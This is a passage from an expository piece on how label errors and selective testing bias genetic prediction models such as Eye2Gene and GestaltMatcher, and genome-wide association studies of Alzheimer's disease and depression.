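Because five guesses are too many for an easy case and too few for a hard one, the team also tested conformal prediction, which varies the number of candidates. It adds genes, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes a threshold, which the developers set using patients whose gene they already know. When the target was to include the right gene for 90% of patients, the sets did so for 90.5% and averaged 8.1 genes. That would exclude most of the 63 genes but still leave a laboratory with several to examine.

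Because its labels come from genetic tests, Eye2Gene cannot correct those tests. Pontikos and colleagues expect it to help doctors decide whom to test and to help laboratories interpret the results. They compared it on 130 patients with Exomiser, which was given clinical features but no sequencing data. Eye2Gene ranked the correct gene at least as high as Exomiser did for more than 75% of the patients, which suggests that a scan contains information a short list of coded symptoms leaves out.

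### Gene labels guessed by specialists

Pontikos and colleagues also asked eight ophthalmologists, with 5–15 years of experience in inherited retinal disease, to name the gene from a single autofluorescence image, using 50 images from 50 Moorfields patients. The doctors made five guesses per image from a list of 36 genes. The model used only its autofluorescence networks and had to choose from all 63 genes.

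The model's five guesses included the right gene for 38 images (76%). The specialists averaged 14.75 images (29.5%), and the best of them reached 18 (36%). Five random picks from 36 genes would include the right one 14% of the time, so the specialists did about twice as well as chance.

This result is a reason for caution about datasets in which someone has inferred the gene from the patient's appearance. A label holds only one gene, and a doctor's first guess cannot be right more often than a list of five guesses that includes it. If these specialists had labelled the 50 images with their first choices, at least 70% of the labels would have been wrong on average. A model trained on such labels would have had little chance of reaching 76%. Eye2Gene could outperform the doctors because it was trained on laboratory results instead of their guesses.

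The 29.5% measures how often specialists were right from images alone, so it doesn't estimate their accuracy in practice. In a clinic, they also know the patient's age when symptoms began, which relatives have the disease and whether the patient has other problems, such as hearing loss. Family history alone can rule out many genes. They can also look at other types of scan, compare images over several years and order electrical tests of the retina. Pontikos and colleagues acknowledge that the image-only comparison leaves out this clinical information.

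The selection of images probably lowered the doctors' scores further. No gene appeared more than twice among the 50, whereas a few common genes account for many of the patients in an ordinary clinic. Knowing that ABCA4 is common therefore helps a specialist in the clinic but hardly at all in this test. The model had also trained on scans from the same hospital, while five of the eight doctors worked elsewhere. To measure how accurate specialists' gene labels are in practice, researchers would need to give specialists complete records for a series of ordinary patients, ask them to name one gene per patient, and compare the answers with later laboratory results.

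## Biases in gene prediction from selective testing and circular labels

Laboratory results make better gene labels than specialists' guesses, but many patients never get a result. Keeping only genetically confirmed patients removes most of the wrong labels but also changes who is in the dataset. In *Automated syndrome diagnosis by three-dimensional facial imaging*, Hallgrímsson, Aponte and colleagues (2020) scanned the faces of 3,327 people with 396 syndromes. Only 1,555 had a molecular diagnosis, so a confirmed-only rule would discard 53% of the participants.

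The discarded patients often differ from those who received the confirmatory test, and this difference causes an error called verification bias. If the two groups were alike, the developer would lose only precision.

### Five filters between a patient and a gene label

A hypothetical 58-year-old man has pattern dystrophy, an inherited retinal disease that usually appears in adulthood. His is caused by a PRPH2 variant, and he is losing central vision. He would enter a dataset of confirmed cases only if he passed five filters.

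A doctor must suspect an inherited disease before ordering a genetic test. Pontikos and colleagues point out that age-related macular degeneration can look much like an inherited retinal disease. In a 58-year-old, it is also the more obvious guess. Doctors tend to miss genetic syndromes when the facial features are mild or unfamiliar. Lesmann and colleagues, who built the GestaltMatcher Database, cite research in which European clinicians failed to recognise unusual facial features in people of African ancestry. Hallgrímsson and colleagues found that their classifier often assigned apparently unaffected relatives to the syndrome of the affected family member. Some of those relatives may have an undiagnosed mild form, although ordinary family resemblance could produce the same result.

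Wang, Antonio-Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Disease and Participant-Related Correlates of Genetic Testing Completion for Hereditary Eye Disorders*, studied 1,466 patients with suspected genetic eye disease at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, who had had symptoms for a median of six years before arriving. Hospital records omit people who were never referred, but comparing a clinic's patients with its city's population gives a rough idea of who is missing. At the Sydney heart clinic in *The role of genetic testing in diagnosis and care*, 7.4% of patients were East Asian, compared with 14.8% of the city's population. Differences in how common the diseases are across ethnic groups could explain some of that gap.

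At Johns Hopkins, 1,088 of the 1,466 patients (74%) completed a genetic test. They were younger than the untested patients (a median of 50 years versus 60), and their symptoms had begun earlier (25 versus 37). Completion was 100% for choroideremia and 90% for Usher syndrome, but only 44% for pattern dystrophy, so the man with the PRPH2 variant would probably be missing from the tested group. Even patients with a distinctive disease such as Usher syndrome can lack a result. *Outcomes of genetic testing for Usher syndrome in a diverse population cohort* reports molecular results in the charts of only 70 of 148 patients in South Florida.

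Many genetic tests read only the coding parts of a fixed list of genes, plus a short stretch on either side, so they can miss large deletions and variants deep in non-coding DNA. *Reassessment of variants of uncertain significance in tumor suppressor genes* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reports that DNA sequencing finds an NF1 variant in 80.7% of people who meet the clinical criteria for neurofibromatosis type 1. Sequencing RNA and adding a test for deleted or duplicated segments finds one in 95.8%. These figures come from different studies, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. For the eye tumour retinoblastoma, adding the deletion test raises the detection rate from about 82% to 98%.

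How often genetic testing gives a definite answer also varies with the clinical diagnosis. In *Panel‐based genetic testing for inherited retinal disease screening 176 genes*, the test did so for 93.8% of patients with congenital stationary night blindness, 48.7% of those with an unclassified retinal dystrophy and 37% of those with macular dystrophy.

Of the tested patients at Johns Hopkins, 62% received a likely molecular diagnosis, 16% had a negative result and 22% had an inconclusive one. An inconclusive result meant a variant of uncertain significance, or a single convincing variant in a gene that causes disease only when both copies are faulty. Wang and colleagues also counted a pathogenic variant as a negative result if it did not fit the patient's clinical picture. This rule makes sense in the clinic, because people can carry disease variants unrelated to their symptoms, but it also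 removes patients whose disease looks unusual for their gene from the group with a molecular diagnosis.

In the end, 676 of the 1,466 patients (46%) had a usable gene label. The pass rates below are invented to illustrate how moderate differences at each filter multiply.

| Filter | Typical patients | Unusual patients |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 90% | 70% |
| Referred | 90% | 80% |
| Tested | 80% | 60% |
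| Variant found | 80% | 80% |
| Variant accepted | 90% | 60% |
| Passed all five | 47% | 16% |

Suppose 500 patients are typical and 500 are unusual. About 233 typical and 81 unusual patients reach the dataset, so unusual patients make up half of all patients but only about a quarter of the labelled ones. If a model is right for 90% of typical patients and 50% of unusual ones, its accuracy is 80% on the labelled patients but 70% across all 1,000.

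A developer who knows the pass rates can correct the score by giving each labelled patient a weight of

1 / *P*(solved, given the patient's features).

In this example, each typical patient counts as about 2.1 patients and each unusual patient as about 6.2, which brings the score back to 70%. The correction assumes that solved and unsolved patients with the same recorded features are alike. It cannot help with a group in which no patient was solved. It also usually starts from the patients known to a clinic, so it misses those who were never recognised or referred.

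### How many patients Eye2Gene's accuracy covers

Eye2Gene's developers published enough figures to estimate what the filters removed. According to Pontikos and colleagues, the model's 63 genes account for just over 90% of solved cases in the European population, and testing solves roughly 60–70% of cases. The labels therefore represent about 54–63% of patients (0.9 × 0.6 to 0.9 × 0.7). If the model's top-five accuracy of 83.9% holds for everyone with a confirmed variant in one of those genes, its top five can be confirmed to include the correct gene for about 45–53% of all patients.

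| Share of all patients | If testing solves 60% | If testing solves 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed gene is one of the 63 and in the model's top five | 45% | 53% |
| Confirmed gene is one of the 63, but the model misses it | 9% | 10% |
| Confirmed gene is not one of the 63 | 6% | 7% |
| Unsolved | 40% | 30% |

The model can name only the 63 genes, so it is certain to fail on the third row. Its accuracy on the unsolved patients is unknown. At a solve rate of 60%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 45%, if the model is wrong about every unsolved patient, to 85%, if it is right about all of them. Neither extreme is plausible. Some unsolved patients probably have a variant in one of the 63 genes that the test missed or the laboratory could not interpret. Others will have a variant in a rarer disease gene or in a gene not yet linked to retinal disease, or will have no single-gene disease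 at all.

The tests at five outside hospitals do not narrow this range, because Pontikos and colleagues asked those hospitals for patients with a confirmed variant in one of the 63 genes, and these patients had already passed the same filters. The team's checks for bias found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by ethnicity, age or sex, but they have the same limit because they compared solved patients with one another.

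A separate model from the same team distinguishes inherited retinal disease from similar-looking conditions, such as age-related macular degeneration and drug damage, with an AUC of 0.98. A clinic could run it first to screen out some of these phenocopies before using the gene model, but it would not identify patients whose gene is not among the 63.

### Ancestry and confirmation

At Johns Hopkins, 78% of White patients and 83% of Asian patients completed genetic testing, compared with 63% of Black patients. Black patients made up 24% of the clinic's patients but 20% of those tested. Their odds of receiving a likely molecular diagnosis were 0.37 times those of non-Hispanic White patients (95% confidence interval 0.26–0.51), which further reduces their share of the gene labels. Milder disease is unlikely to explain the lower odds, because Black patients had worse vision on average, and worse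 vision was associated with a higher chance of a diagnosis across the clinic.

One likely cause is that genetic databases hold less information on people of non-European ancestry. Laboratories judge a variant partly by how rare it is in the general population and whether earlier patients had it. At the Sydney heart clinic, 10% of European patients had a suspicious variant of uncertain significance, compared with 15–20% in the other ancestry groups. Testing found an accepted cause in 57% of European patients but in only 12 of 43 (28%) Middle Eastern and North African patients.

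Some differences, however, favour non-European patients. South Asian patients at the Sydney clinic had a yield of 67%, though there were only 30 of them. *Prevalence of mutations in inherited retinal diseases* reports a definite molecular diagnosis for 62% of 74 patients in India and 39% of 57 in the United States, most of whom were non-Hispanic White. In the Indian group, 61% had the same variant on both copies of the gene, compared with 12% of the American group. Having the same variant on both copies often makes a result easier to interpret, because the laboratory does not have to work out whether two different variants lie on separate copies.

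Two American studies found no clear link between ancestry and diagnostic yield. In *Genetic ancestry and diagnostic yield of exome sequencing in a diverse population*, Mavura, Sahin-Hodoglugil and colleagues (2024) sequenced 845 children and fetuses with suspected genetic disorders and found that no ancestry was associated with a lower chance of a positive result. *No association between genetic ancestry and exome sequencing-based diagnosis* found the same for newborns with inherited metabolic diseases, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

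These results are strong evidence against the idea that sequencing inevitably works less well for non-European patients. But everyone in Mavura and colleagues' study received sequencing, so the results were not affected by the uneven selection for testing seen in Baltimore. The team also sequenced both parents in 599 of the 845 cases, which helps a laboratory recognise a new variant in the child without relying as much on population databases. Only six children had more than 87.5% African ancestry, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Seven of the nine children with the most Middle Eastern ancestry had inconclusive results, but this pattern did not recur in the prenatal cases.

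A developer therefore can't assume one correction for each ancestry. The useful figures are the clinic's own counts of how many patients in each group it saw, tested, solved and left with an uncertain variant.

Image collections have a different gap, in the populations they cover. In the GestaltMatcher Database, 67% of patients are European, 19% Asian and 7% African. In Hallgrímsson and colleagues' collection, 83.1% of people with a syndrome described themselves as white. Such collections give a model too few examples of how a syndrome looks in other populations. Lesmann and colleagues found that adding non-European patients to the training set raised top-five accuracy by 11.29%, with no loss for European patients. Collecting more photographs helps with this, but it does not produce gene labels for patients who cannot get a test or whose variants remain uncertain. Wider testing helps an image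 model only if the patients are also photographed.

### How a typical appearance helps a variant gain acceptance

Laboratories classify a variant partly by the clinical features of the patient who carries it. Most follow rules published in 2015 by the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and a partner association, which list types of evidence for and against a variant causing disease. One criterion, PP4, applies when the patient's features are highly specific for a disease with a single genetic cause. It originally counted as weak supporting evidence.

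Current guidance makes it much stronger for some diseases. Biesecker, Byrne and colleagues (2023), in *ClinGen guidance for use of the PP1/BS4 co-segregation and PP4 phenotype specificity*, wrote it for the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a programme that refines the ACMG rules. They use a points system in which a variant starts with a 10.2% probability of being disease-causing and each point roughly doubles the odds:

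odds = (0.102 / 0.898) × 2.08^points.

Six points give a 90% probability of pathogenicity, enough for "likely pathogenic", and ten give 99%, enough for "pathogenic". Under the new guidance, the number of PP4 points depends on how often testing finds a causal variant in the gene among patients with the same features.

| Disease and gene | Typical patients with a causal variant in the gene | PP4 points |
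|---|---|---|
| Marfan syndrome, FBN1 | 91–93% | 5 |
| Cockayne syndrome, ERCC6 | 70% | 4 |
| Tuberous sclerosis, TSC2 | 69% | 4 |
| Tuberous sclerosis, TSC1 | 26% | 1.5 |
| Dilated cardiomyopathy, MYH7 | Under 20% | 0 |

Biesecker and colleagues cap this evidence at five points, one short of "likely pathogenic", because a matching disease implicates the gene rather than the particular variant. A harmless variant may occur alongside the real cause. Laboratories once mistook a benign variant in CFTR, the cystic fibrosis gene, for a cause of disease because it often occurred with a harmful one.

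Suppose two people each have a new FBN1 variant that is absent from population databases (one point) and that software predicts to be damaging (one point). The first has all the features of Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, and receives five more points under PP4. With seven points, the variant has a 95% probability of causing disease, and the case counts as solved. The second has only an enlarged aorta, which several genes can cause, and receives no PP4 points. With two points, the probability is 33%, so the variant stays uncertain. A dataset of solved cases would include the first person and leave out the second, even if both variants are harmful.

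This reasoning is sound for patient care, because typical features do make the gene a more likely cause. The bias appears when someone treats the solved cases as a representative sample of everyone with the disease.

Access to specialists also affects the points. Biesecker and colleagues reserve PP4 for patients who have had a thorough examination, and exclude children too young to show the specific signs. A patient can sometimes benefit from someone else's examination. *Reassessment of FBN1 variants of uncertain significance using updated ClinGen guidance* applied the stronger evidence if an earlier publication described a person with the same variant who met the full Marfan criteria. This does not help a patient whose variant is new. Laboratories also differ in how they use PP4, which was the least consistently applied criterion in a comparison of nine laboratories cited in *Phenotypic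 compatibility and specificity in genomic variant classification*.

The guidance changes which genes appear in a dataset. Kim, Ha and colleagues applied it to 101 variants in seven tumour suppressor genes that had remained uncertain under the older version of the criteria. They reclassified 31 as "likely pathogenic", including 8 of 9 in STK11 and 16 of 31 in NF1, but only 3 of 35 in TSC2 and none of 8 in TSC1. This is partly because STK11 and NF1 each cause a distinctive disease that other genes rarely cause, whereas TSC1 and TSC2 both cause tuberous sclerosis. If two patients with tuberous sclerosis differ only in which of these genes has the variant, the TSC2 case is easier to solve, because more of the earlier solved cases involved TSC2.

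Biesecker and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity. If geneticists wrongly believed that only one gene caused a disease, they could accept harmless variants in that gene as the cause, count those patients as further proof, and never look at other genes. A family could expose the mistake if an affected relative lacked the supposed cause. The team knows of no such family for Marfan syndrome or cystinosis, two of its single-gene examples. For diseases in which testing often finds nothing, the guidance treats the unexplained share of cases as due to an unknown, untested gene.

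A successor to the 2015 rules is still a draft. Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues describe an earlier trial, in which laboratories classified 30 variants, in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*. For 28 of the 30, more than 90% of the answers agreed on whether the variant was harmful, uncertain or benign. ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) gives 14 July 2026 as the start of a third trial phase, and ClinGen warns that the draft's calculator is not for clinical use.

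### When a model supplies the evidence

If a matching face or retina counts as evidence, a model could measure the match. Lesmann, Klinkhammer and Krawitz (2023) argue for this in *The future role of facial image analysis in ACMG classification guidelines*, saying that PP4 now depends too much on the examiner's experience. A score would be more consistent and would make expertise available to laboratories that receive little clinical information. Pontikos and colleagues make a similar case for Eye2Gene. Patients could gain a great deal, since reclassifying an uncertain variant can give a patient access to a clinical trial or a gene-specific treatment.

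Lesmann, Klinkhammer and Krawitz tested the idea with GestaltMatcher, which scores how closely a face resembles those of known patients. They first chose a score threshold for Cornelia de Lange syndrome, a developmental disorder with a distinctive face, and then applied it to 36 new patients with the syndrome and 36 with other syndromes. Of those with the syndrome, 32 scored above the threshold. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio,

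sensitivity / (1 − specificity),

which came to about 33. That exceeds the 18.7 needed for "strong" evidence, worth four points. The ratio was 5 for Coffin-Siris syndrome (moderate evidence) and 2.5 for Smith-Magenis syndrome (supporting).

The tests were too small to establish these levels. The Smith-Magenis figure comes from four patients and four controls. The published table for the Cornelia de Lange test lists 37 controls, one above the threshold and 36 below, probably because the team replaced a zero with a one to avoid dividing by zero. If so, there were no false positives among 36 controls, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 10%. The likelihood ratio would then be about 9, which is only moderate evidence.

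They also describe a real patient with an uncertain variant in NIPBL, a gene for Cornelia de Lange syndrome. The variant's rarity counted as moderate evidence, and a high face score would have added strong evidence. Together these would have been enough to classify the variant as "likely pathogenic". However, Kim, Ha and colleagues give rarity only one point, which would bring the total to five and leave the variant uncertain. Because other genes can also cause the syndrome, a matching face is stronger evidence for the syndrome than for NIPBL.

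If this patient then enters the model's training or test data as a confirmed NIPBL case, the label depends partly on the model's own prediction. This resembles incorporation bias, but it is harder to notice because the genetic test report makes the label look independent of the face.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory has 100 patients with uncertain variants in one gene and accepts a variant only if the model's score is high.

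| True situation | Patients | High score, so accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful variant, typical face | 30 | 27 |
| Harmful variant, unusual face | 20 | 2 |
| Harmless variant, similar-looking disease | 10 | 6 |
| Harmless variant, different appearance | 40 | 0 |

The laboratory accepts 35 variants, of which 29 are harmful and 6 harmless. If the developer tests the model on those 35 patients with the same threshold, it scores 100%, because patients needed a high score to be included. But the model found only 29 of the 50 harmful variants (58%). Retraining on these labels will make the next version even less likely to recognise people with unusual faces, who are 40% of the true cases but only 7% of the correctly labelled ones.

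Real laboratories also require other evidence, which reduces the circularity. But a score worth four points would still supply most of the six points a variant needs.

Dingemans and colleagues applied PhenoScore, which combines a face with a list of clinical features, to 22 people with uncertain variants. It reported a match for 3, no match for 10 and an inconclusive score for 9. Further tests or diagnoses settled six of the variants, providing a small independent check. PhenoScore was inconclusive for two of these and right about three: a harmful CHD8 variant that scored 0.93, and two harmless ARID1B variants that scored 0.03.

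The model was wrong about the sixth case, a person with an EHMT1 variant who scored only 0.04. A test of methylation (chemical marks on DNA that some genetic disorders alter) showed that the variant was harmful. Dingemans and colleagues think the person's features were probably atypical. If the laboratory had relied on the score, it would have left the kind of patient most useful for improving the model out of the training data.

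### Keeping the score out of the labels

The simplest safeguard is to withhold the model's score from the laboratory until the laboratory has classified the variant. The laboratory records this classification with a date, and the dataset uses it as the label. Doctors can then look at the score and revise the classification for the patient's care, but the revision is not used in the training or test labels. The only drawback for patients is a possible short delay.

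For existing datasets, developers can ask laboratories for the points behind each classification and recalculate the total without PP4. If a variant still has six points or more, its label does not depend on PP4. Removing PP4 is not always enough, because other criteria also use the patient's features. For example, a new variant in a child counts for more if the child's disease fits the gene, and a variant counts for more if it has already been seen in several similar patients. The record should show which criteria used the patient's appearance and whether a person or a model judged it. If a doctor and a model both assess the same face, their opinions should count as one piece of evidence.

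Pontikos and colleagues found that Eye2Gene placed members of the same family closer together than random pairs of patients, with an average distance of 41.3 compared with 58.9. A laboratory that wants to use the model's score as evidence should therefore get it from a version trained without data from the patient or any relative.

The best test cases are those whose diagnosis was proved without relying on appearance, such as by the methylation and RNA tests in the PhenoScore study. Requiring such proof for every case would filter the cases in a new way, because these tests exist for only some genes and some kinds of variant. Kim, Ha and colleagues describe a 58-year-old man with kidney cancer and rare skin tumours, a combination that points strongly to the gene FH. His FH variant has seven points, five of them from PP4. Without those five, the variant would be classed as uncertain, although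 the diagnosis is very probably right. He is a reasonable training case if doctors judged his features without a model's help, but developers should not use him to test a model on those same features.

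## Searching for risk genes with clinically diagnosed cases

Most people with Alzheimer's disease or depression have no single causal variant. Part of their risk comes from many common variants with small effects, which researchers look for with a genome-wide association study (GWAS). They collect DNA from thousands of people with the disease (cases) and thousands without it (controls), then compare how often each of several million variants occurs in the two groups. With so many comparisons, chance would produce many apparent differences, so a variant usually counts as a finding only if its P value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Geneticists call the stretch of DNA around such a variant a locus. The labels "case" and "control" usually rest on a clinical diagnosis, and sometimes on weaker evidence.

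### How wrong labels dilute a real difference

Let a risk variant have frequency *p*₁ in people who truly have the disease and *p*₀ in everyone else, and let a fraction *m* of the cases be ordinary controls in disguise. The frequency among the labelled cases is then

(1 − *m*) × *p*₁ + *m* × *p*₀.

Subtracting the controls' frequency, *p*₀, from the cases' frequency leaves (1 − *m*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀), so the difference shrinks by a factor of 1 − *m*. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so the study needs about 1/(1 − *m*)² times as many people. In the NACC autopsies, 20.2% of clinical Alzheimer's cases lacked the pathology. At *m* = 0.2, the study needs about 1.56 times as many people.

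Controls can be mislabelled too. If a fraction *m* of cases don't have the disease and a fraction *c* of controls do, the observed difference in allele frequency between the two groups is 1 − *m* − *c* times the true difference. With *m* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.1, the study needs about twice as many people as it would with correct labels.

The error rate can also differ between carriers and non-carriers of a variant. *A Simple Approximation to Bias in Gene–Environment Interaction Estimates* cites biomarker studies in which 36% of people diagnosed with Alzheimer's who did not carry APOE ε4 had no sign of amyloid, compared with 6% of carriers. The rates can differ even if doctors never see a genetic result. If 80 of 100 labelled cases have Alzheimer's and 20 do not, and 60% of the first group and 25% of the second carry ε4, then 5 of the 53 carriers (9%) and 15 of the 47 non-carriers (32%) are misdiagnosed.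 Researchers who study only non-carriers, hoping to find genes other than APOE, therefore work with less accurate labels. At *m* = 0.36 they need 2.4 times the sample, compared with 1.1 times for carriers.

### When the misdiagnosed share another disease

Misdiagnosed patients are rarely ordinary controls, since something made them ill. If they all have the same other disease, the observed difference for any variant is

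(1 − *m*) × (difference for Alzheimer's) + *m* × (difference for the other disease).

The invented frequencies below use *m* = 0.2.

| Variant raises the risk of | True Alzheimer's | Other disease | Controls | Labelled cases | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's only | 30% | 25% | 25% | 29% | 4 points |
| The other disease only | 25% | 30% | 25% | 26% | 1 point |
| Both | 30% | 30% | 25% | 30% | 5 points |

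The second variant has nothing to do with Alzheimer's disease. In a study of 10,000 cases and 10,000 controls, its one-point difference would fall far short of the usual significance threshold. With 100,000 of each, it would pass easily, so larger studies are more likely to report this kind of error as a finding.

Autopsy data give a rough idea of the scale. Trudel and colleagues found Lewy body pathology in 28.8% of late-onset patients misdiagnosed with Alzheimer's, or about 7% of all late-onset patients given that diagnosis. If Lewy bodies were no more common in the correctly diagnosed patients than in controls, a variant specific to Lewy body disease would differ in frequency between Alzheimer's cases and controls by about 7% as much as in a direct study of Lewy body disease. Detecting it would take roughly 200 times as many cases. A variant that a direct study could find with 500 patients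 would therefore need an Alzheimer's study with 100,000, and studies of that size now exist.

The geneticists Valentina Escott-Price and John Hardy think this has already happened. In a comment on the research news site Alzforum, they say that genes for frontotemporal dementia appeared in a large 2022 study of Alzheimer's disease. In *Genome-wide association studies for Alzheimer's disease* (2022), they also question reports of a genetic overlap between Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. They argue that Alzheimer's cohorts certainly include people with dementia with Lewy bodies, which does share genes with Parkinson's.

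Finding an unexpected gene doesn't prove that the cases were misdiagnosed, because some variants, like the third one in the table, may raise the risk of both diseases. Testing the variant in autopsy-confirmed cases without the other disease would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Estimating the errors from genetic scores

Escott-Price, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic analysis suggests high misassignment rates in clinical Alzheimer's cases and controls*, tried to estimate how many people were in the wrong group, without examining more brains. They used polygenic scores, which add up a person's risk variants, each weighted by its estimated effect. In earlier work, such a score had separated cases from controls with an AUC of 0.84 in an autopsy-confirmed series but only 0.75 in a clinical one. Among people with two copies of APOE ε3, the most common form of the gene,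 the figures were about 0.83 and 0.65.

Wrong labels would produce such a gap, but so would the choice of patients, because clear-cut cases are easier to tell apart from very healthy controls. The confirmed series excluded anyone with a history of stroke, Lewy bodies or another known neurological disease, and its controls had no Alzheimer pathology.

The main calculation used a clinical sample of 3,049 cases and 1,554 controls. Escott-Price and colleagues used the score's accuracy in the two kinds of series to estimate that 2,892 people in the sample truly had Alzheimer's disease. They assumed that 76.6% of the clinical cases (2,336) were correctly diagnosed, so the remaining 556 people with the disease had to be among the controls. That would mean 36% of the controls had Alzheimer's. The same method gave 29% for people with two copies of ε3 and 44.6% in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging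 Initiative (ADNI).

The weak point is the 76.6%. In the autopsy study it comes from, that figure was the sensitivity, but the calculation needs the positive predictive value. The result depends heavily on this number:

| Assumed share of cases with Alzheimer's | Implied hidden cases among controls |
|---|---|
| 76.6%, as in the paper | 36% |
| 80%, as in Trudel and colleagues' lenient threshold | 29% |
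| 90%, as in the earlier NACC analysis | 10% |

Direct counts are closer to the lower end of the range. In the brain-donor data used in *Exceptionally low likelihood of Alzheimer's dementia in APOE2 homozygotes*, 160 of 1,149 donors without cognitive impairment (14%) met the pathological criteria for Alzheimer's, close to the 12% in São Paulo. Researchers followed 262 ADNI controls for an average of 4.7 years, during which 15 (6%) developed Alzheimer's dementia and 47 (18%) developed mild cognitive impairment, which has many causes. More would presumably have declined later. For planning a study, *c* = 0.14 looks like a safer assumption than 0.36. With that value and *m* = 0.2, a study would still need 2.3 times as many people as it would with perfect labels.

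### A parent's dementia as a label

Large biobanks, which store DNA and health data from volunteers, contain few people with Alzheimer's disease because most participants are middle-aged. Many researchers therefore count a participant as a "proxy case" if a parent had dementia. In one study cited in *Downward bias in the association between APOE and Alzheimer's Disease*, 49,275 of the 111,326 cases were proxies.

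Proxy labels, which are based on a parent's diagnosis, weaken the genetic signal even when the diagnosis is correct. A child inherits only one of their two copies of each gene from the affected parent, so the frequency difference is half as large and the study needs four times as many people. If 20% of the parents' diagnoses are also wrong, it needs 1/(0.5 × 0.8)², or 6.25, times as many. Biobanks often have enough participants for this.

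Bias is harder to compensate for. In *Pervasive biases in proxy genome-wide association studies*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) traced large discrepancies between proxy studies and studies of diagnosed patients to survival bias and uneven participation in the survey of parents' illnesses.

Differences in survival can mislead these searches. Suppose 30% of parents who reach 85 develop dementia, compared with 5% of those who die younger, whatever their education. If half of the highly educated parents reach 85 but only 30% of the others do, then 17.5% of the first group and 12.5% of the second develop dementia. Variants associated with longer education will then look like risk variants for Alzheimer's, although education makes no difference to the risk at any age. Participation adds to the problem because researchers commonly drop people who answer "do not know" about their parents' health,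 and these people may differ from the rest.

Wu and colleagues found that proxy studies give highly misleading genetic correlations between Alzheimer's risk and education. A genetic correlation measures how far the same variants across the genome influence two traits. Researchers from Lille commented on Alzforum that proxy data have led other studies to link longer education with a higher risk of Alzheimer's, a result the Lille researchers regard as spurious.

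The Lille group nevertheless defends proxy cases as a way to find the strongest variants. They say that variants passing the genome-wide threshold have similar effects whether or not a study includes proxies, and that the known biases mainly distort results for variants with small effects. They also warn that newly discovered variants will tend to have small effects, so the biases could in future affect variants that pass the threshold too.

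*GWAS on family history of Alzheimer's disease*, an early argument for using family history as a proxy for diagnosis, reported a genetic correlation of nearly 1 between proxy and diagnosed disease. But it also noted that many diagnosed patients had no biomarker or autopsy confirmation, so the two labels could share errors. *Identification of 16 novel Alzheimer's disease susceptibility loci*, which used proxy cases to gain statistical power, found that this agreement was limited to more homogeneous biobanks such as UK Biobank, and perhaps to people of European ancestry.

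### Brief questions about depression

Depression has no autopsy finding or biomarker to serve as a reference standard, so researchers can only compare looser labels with stricter ones. *Minimal phenotyping yields genome-wide association signals of low specificity for major depression* (Cai, Revez and colleagues, 2020) compares such labels in UK Biobank. The loosest definition included anyone who had ever seen a family doctor for nerves, anxiety, tension or depression. The strictest used an online questionnaire covering the full diagnostic criteria for major depression, including symptoms, duration and impairment.

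Common variants explained 14% of the variation in risk for the loose definition and 26% for the strict one. In Cai and colleagues' simulations, counting healthy people or people with other conditions as cases reduced this percentage. Lowering the bar for a diagnosis to include milder cases does not reduce it in the standard statistical model of disease risk.

The loose definitions yielded 27 loci. Ten of these also had significant effects on strictly defined depression, but all ten were associated with neuroticism, smoking and schizophrenia as well. They also had effects in people who had sought help but had never had two weeks of low mood or loss of interest, which a diagnosis of major depression requires.

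The other 17 loci may still matter for major depression, because the strict sample was much smaller and could have missed them. That sample also yielded too few loci for Cai and colleagues to check whether strict findings are more specific. The strict label was also based on self-report, without a clinical interview.

### When a larger, noisier sample is better

Researchers who use loose labels reply that they find more genes. *Genome-wide association study of depression phenotypes in UK Biobank* identified 14 variants with a broad definition of depression, two with a narrower one and one with hospital codes. Sixteen of these 17 variants had effects in the same direction in data from the testing company 23andMe, and seven were significant there. This is good evidence that the associations are not due to chance, but the 23andMe cases were also self-reported, so the replication does little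 to show whether the variants are specific to major depression.

The dilution formula gives a rule for random errors. A noisy study has more power than a clean one if

*N*(noisy) × (1 − *m*)² > *N*(clean).

If 40% of its cases are misdiagnosed, a study of 100,000 people has about as much statistical power as a study of 36,000 correctly labelled people. It is still more useful than a correctly labelled study of 10,000, but less useful than one of 50,000 if the same budget would cover it.

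Cai and colleagues' prediction test fits this rule. They built polygenic scores from each definition and used them to predict major depression in separate groups of patients. The full loose sample, with 113,260 cases, predicted best, though its AUC was only 0.56. When they cut every sample to 7,500 cases and 42,500 controls, the strict definition gave the best prediction, with an AUC of 0.52. They estimated that a strict sample less than half the size of the loose one would predict equally well.

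A small, carefully chosen sample can sometimes reveal risk loci before larger studies do. The CONVERGE study recruited Chinese women with recurrent major depression that a health professional had diagnosed. According to *Multiple measures of depression to enhance validity of major depressive disorder*, it was the first to find and replicate loci for the disorder, with 5,303 cases, when the largest study at the time had 9,240. Adding cases that meet a looser definition can also help when they share the same genetic risk. *A continuum of genetic liability for minor and major depression* added 620 people with minor depression to 3,664 with major depression and found stronger evidence at two known loci.

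The argument for larger samples is therefore strong for detecting any association or predicting risk, provided most diagnostic errors are close to random. It fails when the goal is to learn which genes are linked to one particular disease and the misdiagnosed cases share another disease.

### Labels predicted by a model

Biobanks often lack the diagnosis a researcher wants, so some teams train a model to predict it and then run the association study on the predictions. *Deep learning-based phenotype imputation on population-scale biobank data increases genetic discoveries* (An, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues, 2023) is one example. The additional discoveries made this way are useful only if they concern the disease itself.

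A model for type 2 diabetes, for example, would probably rely heavily on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar but also depends on how long red blood cells live. A variant that affects only red blood cells would change the predicted risk, and the study would report it as a diabetes variant. This error could occur even if the model were highly accurate for most patients.

In *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025) explain that treating predicted outcomes as if they were observed causes bias and understates uncertainty. The bias arises because the study measures each variant's association with the predicted disease status, which generally differs from its association with the disease. The uncertainty is understated because the analysis ignores both the model's errors and the natural variation that predictions leave out. They stress that high accuracy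 doesn't guarantee correct estimates or valid confidence intervals.

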